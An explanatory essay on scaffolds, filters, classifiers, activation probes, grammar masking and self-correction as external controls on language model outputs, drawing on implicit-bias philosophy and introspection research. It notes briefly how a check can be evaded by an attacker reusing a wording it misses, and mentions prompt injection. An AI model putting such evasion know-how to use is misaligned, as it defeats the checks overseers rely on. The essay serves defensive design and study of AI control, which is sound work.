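# External scaffolds and checks for controlling the automatic outputs of language models

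## Automatic outputs and indirect control

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Companies build chat assistants, coding agents and other products on these models, and the products sometimes state falsehoods, leak private information, write insecure code, or follow instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page. Developers can respond by training a better model or by adding external controls, such as a filter that blocks harmful answers, a rule that keeps an agent out of certain files, or tests that run the code before anyone uses it. External controls matter because a model has only a weak and uneven ability to observe why it produces a given output or to hold one back. How well they can compensate for this depends partly on how the model generates text.

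### The generation loop

A model takes in and puts out text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the network computes one number for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the number the network assigns to token i, and T is the "temperature", which the operator sets. The lower T is, the more the probability is concentrated on the most likely tokens. The program that runs the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the network to compute new probabilities. The loop stops when the program draws an end-of-text marker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a practitioner's handbook on fast decision software, also describes current language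 models as generating text token by token.

The loop has no step for changing or removing earlier tokens. Once the program appends a token, that token is part of the input for everything after it. The model may later produce an apology and a correction, but the wrong words stay in the text and keep affecting the probabilities of later tokens.

Suppose a user asks whether 91 is prime and wants a one-word answer followed by a reason. (91 looks prime, but it equals 7 × 13.) Suppose also, using invented figures, that the model gives the first token "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.4. If the model samples "Yes", it then computes how a text that begins with "Yes" is likely to continue, which is usually with a reason why 91 is prime. Say that happens 95% of the time, while in the other 5% the text arrives at 7 × 13 and contradicts itself. Then 0.6 × 0.95, or 57%, of all runs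 end in a wrong answer with a matching false reason, and another 3% contradict themselves. If the user instead asks for the factors first and the verdict last, the same network may rarely go wrong, because the text already contains 7 × 13 when it reaches the verdict.

### What makes an output automatic

An output is automatic if the model produces it without a separate, reliable internal process that inspects it and can stop it. The output may be text or an action, such as a command that a coding agent runs. The definition depends on function, not on speed, effort or consciousness, and most outputs that meet it are fine.

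Psychologists pack more into the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) traces the contrast between automatic and controlled processing to the cognitive psychology of the 1970s. Researchers then took controlled processing to be voluntary, limited in capacity and demanding of attention, and automatic processing to run without attention, to have almost unlimited capacity and to resist voluntary suppression. For language models only the difficulty of suppression matters. (The "attention" mechanism inside these networks is a mathematical operation and shares little with the psychologists' term except the name.)

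Roitman applies the psychological labels the other way round. He calls language models "System 2" machines, after the slow, deliberate mode of thought in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, and reserves "System 1", the fast, automatic mode, for models that return a decision in one pass or a few. This is a sensible way to sort software by speed and cost. But a slow, sequential process can still lack any dependable means of stopping itself, so Roitman's System 2 machines can produce automatic outputs.

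Reasoning models are the harder case because developers train them to generate a long working text, usually hidden from the user, before the answer. Asked whether 91 is prime, such a model may start with "Yes", try small divisors, find 7 × 13 and then answer "No". This looks like inspecting an output and stopping it, and it often keeps the wrong answer from reaching the user. But the same loop generates both the working text and the answer. A line such as "wait, try 7" appears if the program happens to draw those tokens, and no second mechanism guarantees that it appears when the draft is wrong, or that the final answer agrees with it. The final answer may well be less automatic than it would be without the working text, but the text that corrects it is still generated automatically. Experiments are needed to measure how often the correction works.

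"Automatic" is therefore best treated as a matter of degree, in models as in humans. Levy observes in *Am I A Racist* that nearly everything people do while awake comes from some mixture of automatic and controlled processes.

### The control that people lack

Implicit bias raises a similar problem of control in people, which philosophers have argued about at length. *Implicit Bias, Character, and Control* (Holroyd and Kelly, 2016) defines implicit biases as automatic associations that influence what people do, often without their reflective awareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Frank, who sincerely believes that women and men are equally suited to careers outside the home but distrusts feedback from female co-workers, or hires men over equally qualified women. Psychologists still dispute how well tests of implicit bias predict behaviour, but that dispute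 does not settle the philosophical question of what kind of control people could have over responses they neither notice nor endorse.

Reflective control means noticing one's own response, judging it, and stopping or changing it because of that judgment. The philosophers Jennifer Saul and Neil Levy both doubt that people have much of this control over their implicit biases. In *Ranking Exercises in Philosophy and Implicit Bias* (2012), Saul reads the psychological research as showing that people cannot readily control these biases by conscious effort and generally cannot find them by introspection, even while acting on them. She warns that simply trying hard not to be biased is unlikely to work and may make things worse.

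Levy, in *Implicit bias and moral responsibility*, argues that implicit attitudes block "personal-level control", meaning control that is deliberate and deliberative. People cannot exercise this control over an influence they are unaware of. Invented reasons make the unawareness worse, because someone with a plausible reason sees nothing to correct. In a discussion under a companion post, *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, Levy describes hiring studies in which participants choose a male candidate and cite his qualifications. When the experimenters swap the candidates' genders but keep the qualifications the same, participants still choose the man, now citing the qualifications that had not been enough when a woman held them.

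Levy's second argument applies somewhat better to machines than his first. He accepts that control need not be deliberate. A great tennis player adjusts her strokes to the court, the weather and her opponent without thinking about it. On the view that Levy adopts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, she controls her strokes because her behaviour responds systematically to reasons. Implicit attitudes fail this test too, because they respond to reasons only unevenly. In one experiment that Levy cites, participants preferred drinks with sugar from a jar labelled as sucrose to drinks with sugar from a jar labelled "not sodium cyanide, not poison", apparently because the process behind the preference did not register the word "not".

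A language model that refused dangerous requests in every phrasing, language and setting would have control in the tennis player's sense, whether or not it reflects. If a model refuses one wording of a request but complies with another, it lacks that control, and for someone trying to make a product safe, this inconsistency is a more pressing problem than the absence of self-awareness.

### Ecological control

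Holroyd and Kelly grant that people often lack "intervention control" over implicit bias, meaning the ability to stop or redirect a behaviour as it unfolds. A member of an interview panel, for example, can't catch a biased evaluation halfway through and correct it by thinking about it. But they argue that this view of control is too narrow. People acquire good character over time by practising and arranging their circumstances, not by deciding to have it on the spot. This is indirect control, which means shaping a response through surroundings, aids or procedures.

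They develop the idea using the philosopher Andy Clark's concept of ecological control. Clark (2007), in *Soft selves and ecological control*, defines this as "the kind of top-level control that does not micro-manage every detail". It leaves much of the work to subsystems that run on their own. Even reaching for a coffee mug works like this, since visual and motor systems outside the person's awareness shape the grasp. Clark also counts things outside the body among the resources a person can recruit. For example, someone who organises her office to make her work easier relies on the room for part of the control.

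Holroyd and Kelly then look for props of this kind that counter bias. A person can change her environment by hanging pictures of admired Black celebrities in her office, since an early study found that such images weakened some implicit racial biases, or by removing details from job applications that would trigger a bias. She can also use mental props, such as rehearsing a specific plan like "If I see a Black face, I will think 'safe'" until the response comes without effort. A person's values can also reduce bias automatically. In a 2011 study by Moskowitz and Li, participants who were actively committed to treating people fairly showed less implicit bias, even when the experimenters gave them other mental tasks to rule out conscious effort.

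The evidence for these examples is uneven. Much of it comes from the laboratory, and Holroyd and Kelly themselves report that some strategies fail, others backfire, and common sense is a poor guide to their effects. The case for removing names is stronger because it doesn't require the bias to change. A marker who doesn't know whose essay she is reading usually has no gender to react to, and Saul cites studies in which women students received higher grades under anonymous marking. Levy recommends the same type of remedy, modeled on orchestra auditions behind a screen, and advises against relying on self-awareness. The two camps disagree about blame and character but nearly agree on what a hiring committee should do.

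### Where the comparison breaks

Holroyd and Kelly distinguish between exercising ecological control and taking it. The tennis player exercises it when she returns a shot from the baseline by instinct, and takes it when she decides, on reflection, to practise that shot. They acknowledge that taking it requires an agent who can control her behaviour reflectively at least some of the time. The person who strips names from applications suspects that she is biased, minds it, and chooses a remedy. A language model ordinarily does none of this. The developer (the company that builds the model, or the product around it) finds the fault, then chooses and installs a remedy that serves the developer's own values.

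Saul's examples narrow the gap somewhat. Anonymous marking is usually an institution's policy, and it works even on markers who think they are fair. A developer is to a model roughly what a university is to its markers. But a marker who recognises a student's handwriting can say so, whereas nobody can rely on a model to report that a safeguard has stopped working. Some AI agents write notes and checklists for their own later use, which is closer to setting up one's own props, but the notes are produced by the same loop as the agent's other outputs.

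The weak point of these controls is therefore the developer's knowledge. Holroyd and Kelly accept that a person's ability to take ecological control of a bias depends on her awareness of it. They also discuss the philosopher Jonathan Webber's challenge that people may have biases about race, age, gender, height, class, education and much else, and no one can plausibly set up a countermeasure for each. They reply partly that a person still deserves credit for trying, but that doesn't help a developer whose filter misses a failure. They also reply that good general habits protect against more biases than single fixes do. For a model, the nearest thing to forming a habit is training.

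### Where the devices act

The introductory website AISafety.info defines scaffolding as code built around a language model to augment its capabilities, and more loosely as any structure that calls a model as a subroutine. For control purposes, the scaffold is the program that determines the model's input, the steps it takes and what happens to its output. It can therefore withhold tools from the model as well as provide them. An external check is a procedure outside the model's own generation that accepts, rejects or flags an output. Many checks run inside the scaffold, but human review also counts as a check.

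A hospital might use an assistant that can draft and email letters, and want to keep it from disclosing one patient's record to another patient.

- **On the input**, the scaffold can remove every record that the letter doesn't need, much as a hiring committee removes names. The model can't copy out what it never received.
- **During generation**, the program can set the probability of certain tokens to zero or require a checklist before the letter. It can also run a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the network (its activations), and halt the loop when the score climbs.
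- **On the finished output**, a classifier, meaning a trained model that scores text for membership in a category, can look for patient data. A verifier, which tests an output against a stated criterion, can compare the details in the letter with the addressee's own file, and a second language model can give an opinion.
- **On the effects**, a permission rule can block mail to any address that the hospital has not approved, whatever the letter contains.
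- **In later training**, the developer can collect the verdicts of these checks and adjust the network so that bad drafts become rarer.

Each position has drawbacks. A filter on the input cannot examine the output. A check on the finished letter can examine the whole text, but it delays the reply, and if the product displays words as the model generates them, the user has already read half the letter by the time the check rejects it. Permission rules work without interpreting the text, but they stop only the harms that pass through the channel they guard. A rule that restricts letters to approved addresses, for example, does not stop a letter to the wrong patient at an approved address.

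Training is also the only item here that changes the model itself. If a filter is removed, the model produces what it produced before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction for people, between interventions that change a biased association and those that leave it in place but keep it from affecting judgement and behaviour.

### Misses and false alarms

A check can fail by accepting a bad output or by rejecting a good one. Suppose a developer tries a check on 10,000 outputs that human reviewers have already sorted into 100 bad and 9,900 good, with these invented results:

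| | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 9,702 | 198 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,712 | 288 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of bad outputs that the check lets through, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%.

A check's miss rate and false-alarm rate mean little separately, because a check can reach a miss rate of zero by rejecting everything or a false-alarm rate of zero by accepting everything. Most classifiers return a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the system rejects an output. Lowering the threshold catches more bad outputs but also blocks more good ones.

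When bad outputs are rare, a check with a low false alarm rate can still reject mostly good ones. This check's false alarm rate is only 2%, but good outputs outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so 198 of the 288 outputs it rejects (69%) are fine. A person who has to review each rejection will spend most of her time on good outputs. The check also misses 10% of bad outputs, so at a million outputs a day in the same proportions, it would let through 1,000 bad ones.

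Both rates also apply only to the outputs in the test, and an attacker has no reason to stick to those. Once he finds a wording that the check reliably misses, he can send it as often as he likes, and the miss rate for his attempts will be close to 100%.

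## How far models can inspect and correct their own outputs

A model that reliably caught its own mistakes would need far fewer external filters and tests. Current models can catch some of their mistakes, but doing so involves three separate abilities. Suppose a model has just written that 91 is prime. It may detect the error, meaning that its activations carry some sign that something is wrong. It may report the error in its text. And it may correct the output, so that the user ends up with the right answer. Because these abilities are separate, a model can also apologise for a right answer, correct a wrong one without comment, or detect an error without reporting it.

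Researchers have studied whether models can notice and report their own internal states mainly by altering a model's activations and then asking the model about them. To study how models change their answers, researchers ask for revisions and count how many answers get better or worse.

### Concept injection

A model's fluent description of its own thoughts proves little, because its training text is full of people describing theirs. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore planted a known "thought" in the model and checked whether the model's report matched it. This method, concept injection, has four steps:

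1. The researcher sends the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer of the network, just before the answer begins. He does the same for other words and subtracts their average. The result is a list of numbers, v, that represents the concept of bread.
2. He explains to the model that he can inject thoughts into its activations and will do so on some trials.
3. He asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, the program adds v to the activations h at that layer, scaled by a strength α. The network then continues from h + αv instead of h.
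4. A second model grades the answer.

The prompt does not mention bread, so a correct answer must come from the activations. A trial counts as a success only if the model reports a detection before it names the concept, because once it has named the concept, it could get the answer from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers among the Anthropic models that Lindsey tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials. That figure comes from the best of the many combinations of layer and injection strength he tried. Opus 4.1 and the other models that Anthropic had released to customers raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could still be about 3%. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection. This test is closer to the situation of a deployed model,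 which usually gets no warning of what fault to look for.

An injection might also make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. By contrast, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, injection raised the odds of "yes" as much for questions like "Can humans breathe underwater?" as for questions about the injection. This was true for all 40 combinations of layer and strength, so the model's apparent detections were only a bias towards "yes".

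In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) keep the text fixed, inject a concept into the model's activations at one of ten token positions or at none, and ask the model to pick the position. A bias towards answering "yes" can't produce the right position. In three model families, they trace the reports to two small groups of attention heads, the network components that carry information between tokens. "Gate" heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a change at all, and "router" heads in a later layer help select the position.

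None of these experiments involves a mistake, however. Lindsey comes closer with a test in which he inserts a random word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asks whether it meant to say it. Models typically answer that the word was an accident. But if he also injects the concept of bread into the activations from before the word appeared, Opus 4.1 more often accepts the word as intended and makes up a reason for saying it. The model seems to compare the word with a stored representation of what it was about to say.

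A check of this kind could catch an output that departs from what the model computed, but not an error in the computation itself. If the network's calculation wrongly favours "91 is prime", that output matches the trace and passes.

### Detecting an anomaly without identifying it

Lindsey's strict criterion requires the model to detect the injection and name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored detection and naming separately in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Among coherent answers, Qwen detected the injection in 53.9% at its best layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Llama's best figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection on trials without one, although there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

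Of the 4,733 times that Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 3,542 times. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. A model with partial access to the content would presumably make near misses, such as "toast" for "bread". These models instead defaulted to common, concrete, pleasant words, which suggests that they detected something odd and then made up what it was.

Lederman and Mahowald also gave the models a hint before asking the question, by replacing the model's "Ok." with the name of the concept. In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points but detection by at most 11.4, so the two probably depend on different processes.

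Their controls also show that the detections are fragile. At many layers, Qwen's answers attributed an injection to another model about as often as to Qwen itself. Even at one of the better settings, an injected Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The detection rate for the real injection was higher than both at that setting, so the effect is probably real, but many individual detections are uninformative.

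An alarm that doesn't specify the problem could still be useful to a developer, because the scaffold could use it to trigger a stricter check of the output. But the alarm wouldn't show which sentence was wrong or how to repair it.

Sometimes a sign of an injection appears inside the network but not in the text. Lederman and Mahowald took trials in which the model denied any injection and measured which answer the network favoured partway through its layers. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" against "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the late layers then suppressed them. A probe might detect such a signal even when the model's answer omits it.

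The prompt affects how much of this signal the model reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes another team's work, in which accurate information about introspection in the prompt raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%. Training can raise it further. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), Rivera and Africa fine-tuned a Qwen model to detect injections and reached 95.5% with no false positives. But Macar and colleagues also report that fine-tuning for detection can weaken a model's refusals, which might make it more likely to comply with dangerous requests.

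### Comparing self-reports with an outside observer

Even an accurate self-report may contain only what a stranger could have guessed. Psychologists found this problem in people long before anyone tested language models. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers evaluated clothes laid out in a row and chose the rightmost item four times as often as the leftmost. The shoppers said they had chosen by fabric quality and denied that position had mattered.

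In another study, Nisbett and Wilson used lists of words to influence people's later answers. They asked the subjects which words had affected them, and asked outside observers to predict which words would. The observers' guesses were unrelated to the real effects but closely matched the subjects' own guesses. This match suggests that the subjects, like the observers, were working out what would plausibly influence someone, rather than observing themselves inaccurately.

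*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) disputes this inference, arguing that the similarity between observers and subjects is confounded evidence and that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the subject lacks access, since two people can reach the same answer in different ways. But clearly outperforming a well-informed observer is good evidence of access, and the same test works for models. A model's 70% accuracy at predicting its own mistakes means little until someone has checked how well another model predicts those mistakes from the same questions.

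In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback, in which a person watches a readout of her brain activity and learns to change it. They gave the model sentences describing moral or immoral acts and scored each one by measuring the model's activations along a chosen direction, meaning a weighted combination of the activations. They then labelled each sentence 0 or 1 according to its score. After seeing labelled examples, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence.

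Llama-3.1-8B improved as it saw more examples. It did best on the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and worse on directions that had no clear meaning and accounted for little of the variation. Its performance stayed well below the best that the activations would allow. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their own activity.

Singh and colleagues then added the missing comparison by training a simple classifier that used only the network's initial representation of the input words, before any layer had processed them. For labels based on the main directions of variation in the activations, the classifier predicted about as well as the model did, so predicting these labels didn't require access to the model's later states.

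For the moral direction, they used a different control, shuffling the moral and immoral labels at random before fitting the direction. This still gives a definite direction in the model's activations, but a sentence's meaning no longer predicts its score. Accuracy fell close to what a model would get by always giving the more common label. The model therefore probably succeeded originally by sorting the sentences into moral and immoral, which needs no introspection. Models might still have access to more meaningful directions, but these experiments don't show that they do.

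Singh and colleagues also extended concept injection with trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote into the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. A model that inspects its internal state should be able to distinguish this from an injection. When Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B could answer only "injection" or "nothing", they detected real injections but also labelled manipulated prompts as injections. When they could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened.

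This is serious evidence against introspection in those models, but it doesn't settle the question for Opus 4.1, whose internals researchers outside Anthropic can't access to run injection experiments. Singh and colleagues also argue that behaviour alone could never establish introspection in the strong sense, because every task a model performs uses its internal states. This matters less to developers than to philosophers, since a detector of odd inputs may be useful whether or not it counts as introspection, as long as the developer knows that a strange but harmless prompt can set it off.

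Studies disagree on whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and Lederman and Mahowald report that such a model did better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But according to Lindsey, Song and colleagues found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, with no extra advantage when a model predicts itself. If they are right, a close copy of a model could predict its behaviour as well as the model itself could.

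### Steering activations on request

Self-restraint would also require some control over internal states. Ji-An and colleagues tested this by asking the model to write a sentence that would push its activations towards a given label. It did this fairly well for the moral direction and less well for more obscure ones. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may just be writing the kind of sentence it was asked for, since a model that writes an immoral sentence will have the activations that go with such sentences.

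Lindsey's version is harder to explain away because the models copy the same sentence under both instructions. He asked them to copy it while either "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not thinking about it. The models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it, but even when told not to, they represented it slightly more strongly than a word nobody had mentioned. In Opus 4.1, the representation faded by the last layer, so it didn't affect the copied sentence.

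Models have some influence over their activations, but stopping a bad output is much harder than suppressing a stray topic. The model has to recognise that a sentence is false, or that a command will delete the wrong files, and then not produce it.

### Revising answers without outside help

Self-correction, a model's revision of its own answer without new information from outside, is a more practical test because it measures the answers that users receive. Whether it helps depends on two rates. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that the revision fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after revision is then

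a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

and revision helps only if (1 − a)f is greater than a·s. A model that starts at 95.5% has about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so it has to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. A good model therefore needs to be very sure before it changes anything.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the models they tested became less accurate when asked to review their answers and answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two rounds of review, and GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of 200 problems. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and asking the model to look for problems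 seems to have pushed it towards one of them.

Earlier papers had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on the maths problems and 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Guessing could explain most of the gain on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, so a model that knew its first answer was wrong and guessed twice at random among the rest would fix half its errors and reach about 88%. Guessing is little help with maths problems, so fixing about a third of the errors there shows that GPT-3.5 had some real ability to correct its answers, but it could not tell which ones needed correcting.

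*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tests small language models with an oracle that supplies information about the right answer, and uses the results as an upper bound on self-correction. A model that fails to improve with this help can't be expected to improve without it.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the field and found that many experiments had overstated how well models correct themselves. Some used the correct answers, as above. Others made the first attempt weaker than it needed to be, for example by giving the model a search engine only when it revised. Huang and colleagues had found a clear case of a weak first attempt in a task that involved writing text under constraints. In the original study, self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first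 prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered it to 75.1.

Studies also often fail to compare self-correction with other uses of the same computing time. When Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate one another's answers on GSM8K, accuracy reached 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

Kamoi and colleagues conclude that no study up to May 2024 had shown prompted models correcting themselves on general tasks. The exceptions they found were tasks unusually well suited to checking, such as questions whose answer is a list that the model can verify item by item. They identify feedback as the bottleneck, meaning that models have trouble noticing their errors.

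Later work is more favourable, but the results vary by model and task. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write the first 100 tokens of a solution to a maths problem. Another model then inserted an error, such as a misplaced decimal point, and the original model continued from the altered text as if it had written the error itself.

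On GSM8K, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 reached the right answer 89.3% of the time despite a planted error, compared with 96.4% without one. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the smaller Gemma 2 27B from 90.8% to 12.1%. Some models marked their corrections with "Wait" or "However", while others switched to the right number without mentioning the mistake. The reasoning model QwQ recovered 66.4% of the time when the planted error was in its own text but only 24.0% when another model had written the text, so its ability to correct errors apparently depended on a familiar style.

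Silver and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. If the problem gives 1.2 and the planted error is 1.5, a model that would never have written 1.5 has good reason to treat it as odd. The errors a model makes on its own are ones it rates as likely, so they don't stand out in this way.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested natural errors in five models and found that self-correction produced gains on every benchmark when they pooled results across the models. The size of the gain depended heavily on whether the model could check its answer. In SAT problems, the model must find true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. These values can be hard to find, but the model can check them just by putting them into the formula. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's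 Last Exam) consists of expert-level questions. The table gives some of their results as percentages of all questions.

| Model and task | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6 | 65.0 | 32.5 | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE multiple choice | 11.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
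| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE multiple choice | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

On SAT, the models identified the wrong answers and mostly left the right ones alone. On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 initially answered 11% of questions correctly but then abandoned 77% of those right answers, or 8.5 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro abandoned 27% of its right answers. Both models' accuracy still rose slightly, but a model that discards right answers at this rate is closer to answering again than to finding errors. In the word game Codenames, Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

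Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote over several answers, so it is unclear whether revision was the best use of the extra computation. They also did not test long-form writing or code. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), which proposes a more structured method, likewise describes prompted self-correction as brittle and mostly applicable to large models. The practical lesson for developers is to ask a model to revise when the task gives it explicit conditions to check, and to count the answers that revision spoils as well as those it repairs.

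### What each device has to supply

The external devices can make up for different parts of this weakness. The table shows where each ability comes from with each device.

| Device | Noticing | Saying so | Changing the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission or word rule | Not needed | Not needed | The rule blocks it |
| Classifier | Classifier | Classifier's score | Scaffold blocks it or requests a new draft |
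| Activation probe | Model's activations | Probe's score | Scaffold |
| Checklist | Model | Model, at a required step | Model |
| Test or other verifier | Verifier | Verifier | Model, in a new attempt |
| Model judge | Second model | Second model | First model or scaffold |
| Audit of many outputs | Auditor | Auditor | Developer |
| Training on verdicts | Checks used in training | Checks used in training | Training, for later outputs |

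Checklists rely most on the model's own abilities. They can make it review an answer, but if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the review may introduce as many errors as it fixes. A probe helps only when the network internally represents a problem that the text omits. Classifiers, verifiers and judges detect problems from outside the model, and the evidence suggests that detection is where models need most help, but many of these tools still rely on the model to produce a better draft. GPT-3.5 fixed only about a third of its wrong maths answers even when the correct answers were used to decide when it should try again, so the scaffold also needs a fallback for drafts that keep failing, such as withholding the answer or passing it to a person.

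## Rules that block certain words and actions

A rule that makes an output impossible works even if neither the model nor anything outside it detects a problem. The program that runs a model can exclude a token before sampling, and an operating system can reject a command regardless of how the model justifies it. Such a rule blocks every instance of exactly what it specifies, but developers can only write rules about things a program can recognise mechanically, such as a string of characters, a file or a network address. They usually want to prevent outcomes such as a wrong diagnosis or the loss of someone's work, which these rules cover only in part.

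### How a grammar restricts the next token

Developers restrict a model's text most often when another program has to read it. To book an appointment, for example, calendar software needs a date and a time in fixed fields, usually in JSON, a notation for named fields and their values. A schema specifies which fields the JSON must contain and what kind of value each can hold.

Constrained decoding enforces a schema, or any other formal grammar, while the model generates. Suppose a program asks a model whether 91 is prime and accepts only two replies, `{"prime": true}` and `{"prime": false}`. The procedure is:

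1. Before generation starts, software compiles the schema into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each state corresponds to a point in the reply, such as just after the colon. Formats with unlimited nesting also need a memory of which brackets are still open.
2. At each step, the software finds the set A of tokens that could still lead to a permitted reply. After the colon, A contains only tokens that begin to spell "true" or "false".
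3. The software sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. The program draws a token, and the automaton moves to its next state.

If p(i) is the model's original probability for an allowed token i, the rescaled probability is

q(i) = p(i) / Σ_{j in A} p(j)

Engineers call this masking. A prompt that asks for JSON makes an opening brace more likely, whereas a mask makes everything else impossible. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), one of several recent papers on the technique, explains that masking ensures any finished output fits the grammar, but not that the model finishes or that the content is right. A reply that hits the length limit halfway through is still an invalid fragment, and the model in the example can still answer "true".

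Models often miss format requirements when nothing enforces them. In *Inference-Time Feedback for Reasoning Controllability in Diffusion Language Models*, Barbour and Zhan (2026) asked models for scientific answers under fixed headings. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, included every heading in 56% of its answers, but in only 28% after it had criticised and revised its own work. The tight length limit of 256 tokens may explain part of this, but a mask could have required the headings directly. Some of the other requirements, such as never repeating a bullet point, are hard to write as a grammar.

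Masking used to slow generation considerably. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) predicted that it would at least halve the speed of two open models on a current system, but measured a slowdown by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.27. Masking's effect on the content of the answers is a bigger concern.

### How masking distorts the choice

The mask removes tokens that can't lead to a valid ending, but it doesn't account for how likely the remaining tokens are to lead to one. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B a probability of 0.1, and that it reaches a valid ending 1% of the time when the text starts with A and 90% of the time when it starts with B.

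| First token | Probability | Chance of a valid ending | Valid outputs per 1,000 unrestricted runs | Share of valid outputs | Share under masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1% | 9 | 9% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 90% | 90 | 91% | 10% |

When the model runs without restriction, only about 9% of its valid outputs start with A, but with masking 90% do. Both tokens can lead to a valid ending, so the mask allows both at the first step, and the program draws A nine times out of ten. After A, the mask forces a valid continuation, which the unrestricted model would produce only once in a hundred runs. Masking therefore multiplies the probability of valid texts that begin with A by 100, and of those that begin with B by only 1.1.

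*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case with strings of five binary digits. The grammar allows 00000 and any string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. If the model chooses each digit with equal probability, all 17 should be equally likely. But masking produces 00000 half the time, because once the first digit is 0 there is only one way to continue.

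To keep the model's own proportions, the program would have to weight each token by the chance that the text ends validly from there. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) sets this out formally. In the example, the program would compare 0.9 × 0.01 with 0.1 × 0.90. Computing these chances exactly is impractical for real text because it requires adding up every possible continuation. A simple alternative is to let the model write freely and discard invalid outputs. This preserves the proportions, but only 9.9% of runs in the example are valid, so each usable output takes about ten attempts. With a strict schema and a weak model, it could take thousands.

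Özgü and colleagues instead trained a small model to use the state of the parser, the software that tracks the position in the grammar, to estimate the chance that an output would end validly. They trained it on 1,000 unrestricted outputs for each grammar. On average, the corrected outputs were four to five times closer to the right proportions than masked ones, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking alone. The correction moves outputs toward what the model would write when its unrestricted output happened to be valid, so it is useful only if those valid outputs are good.

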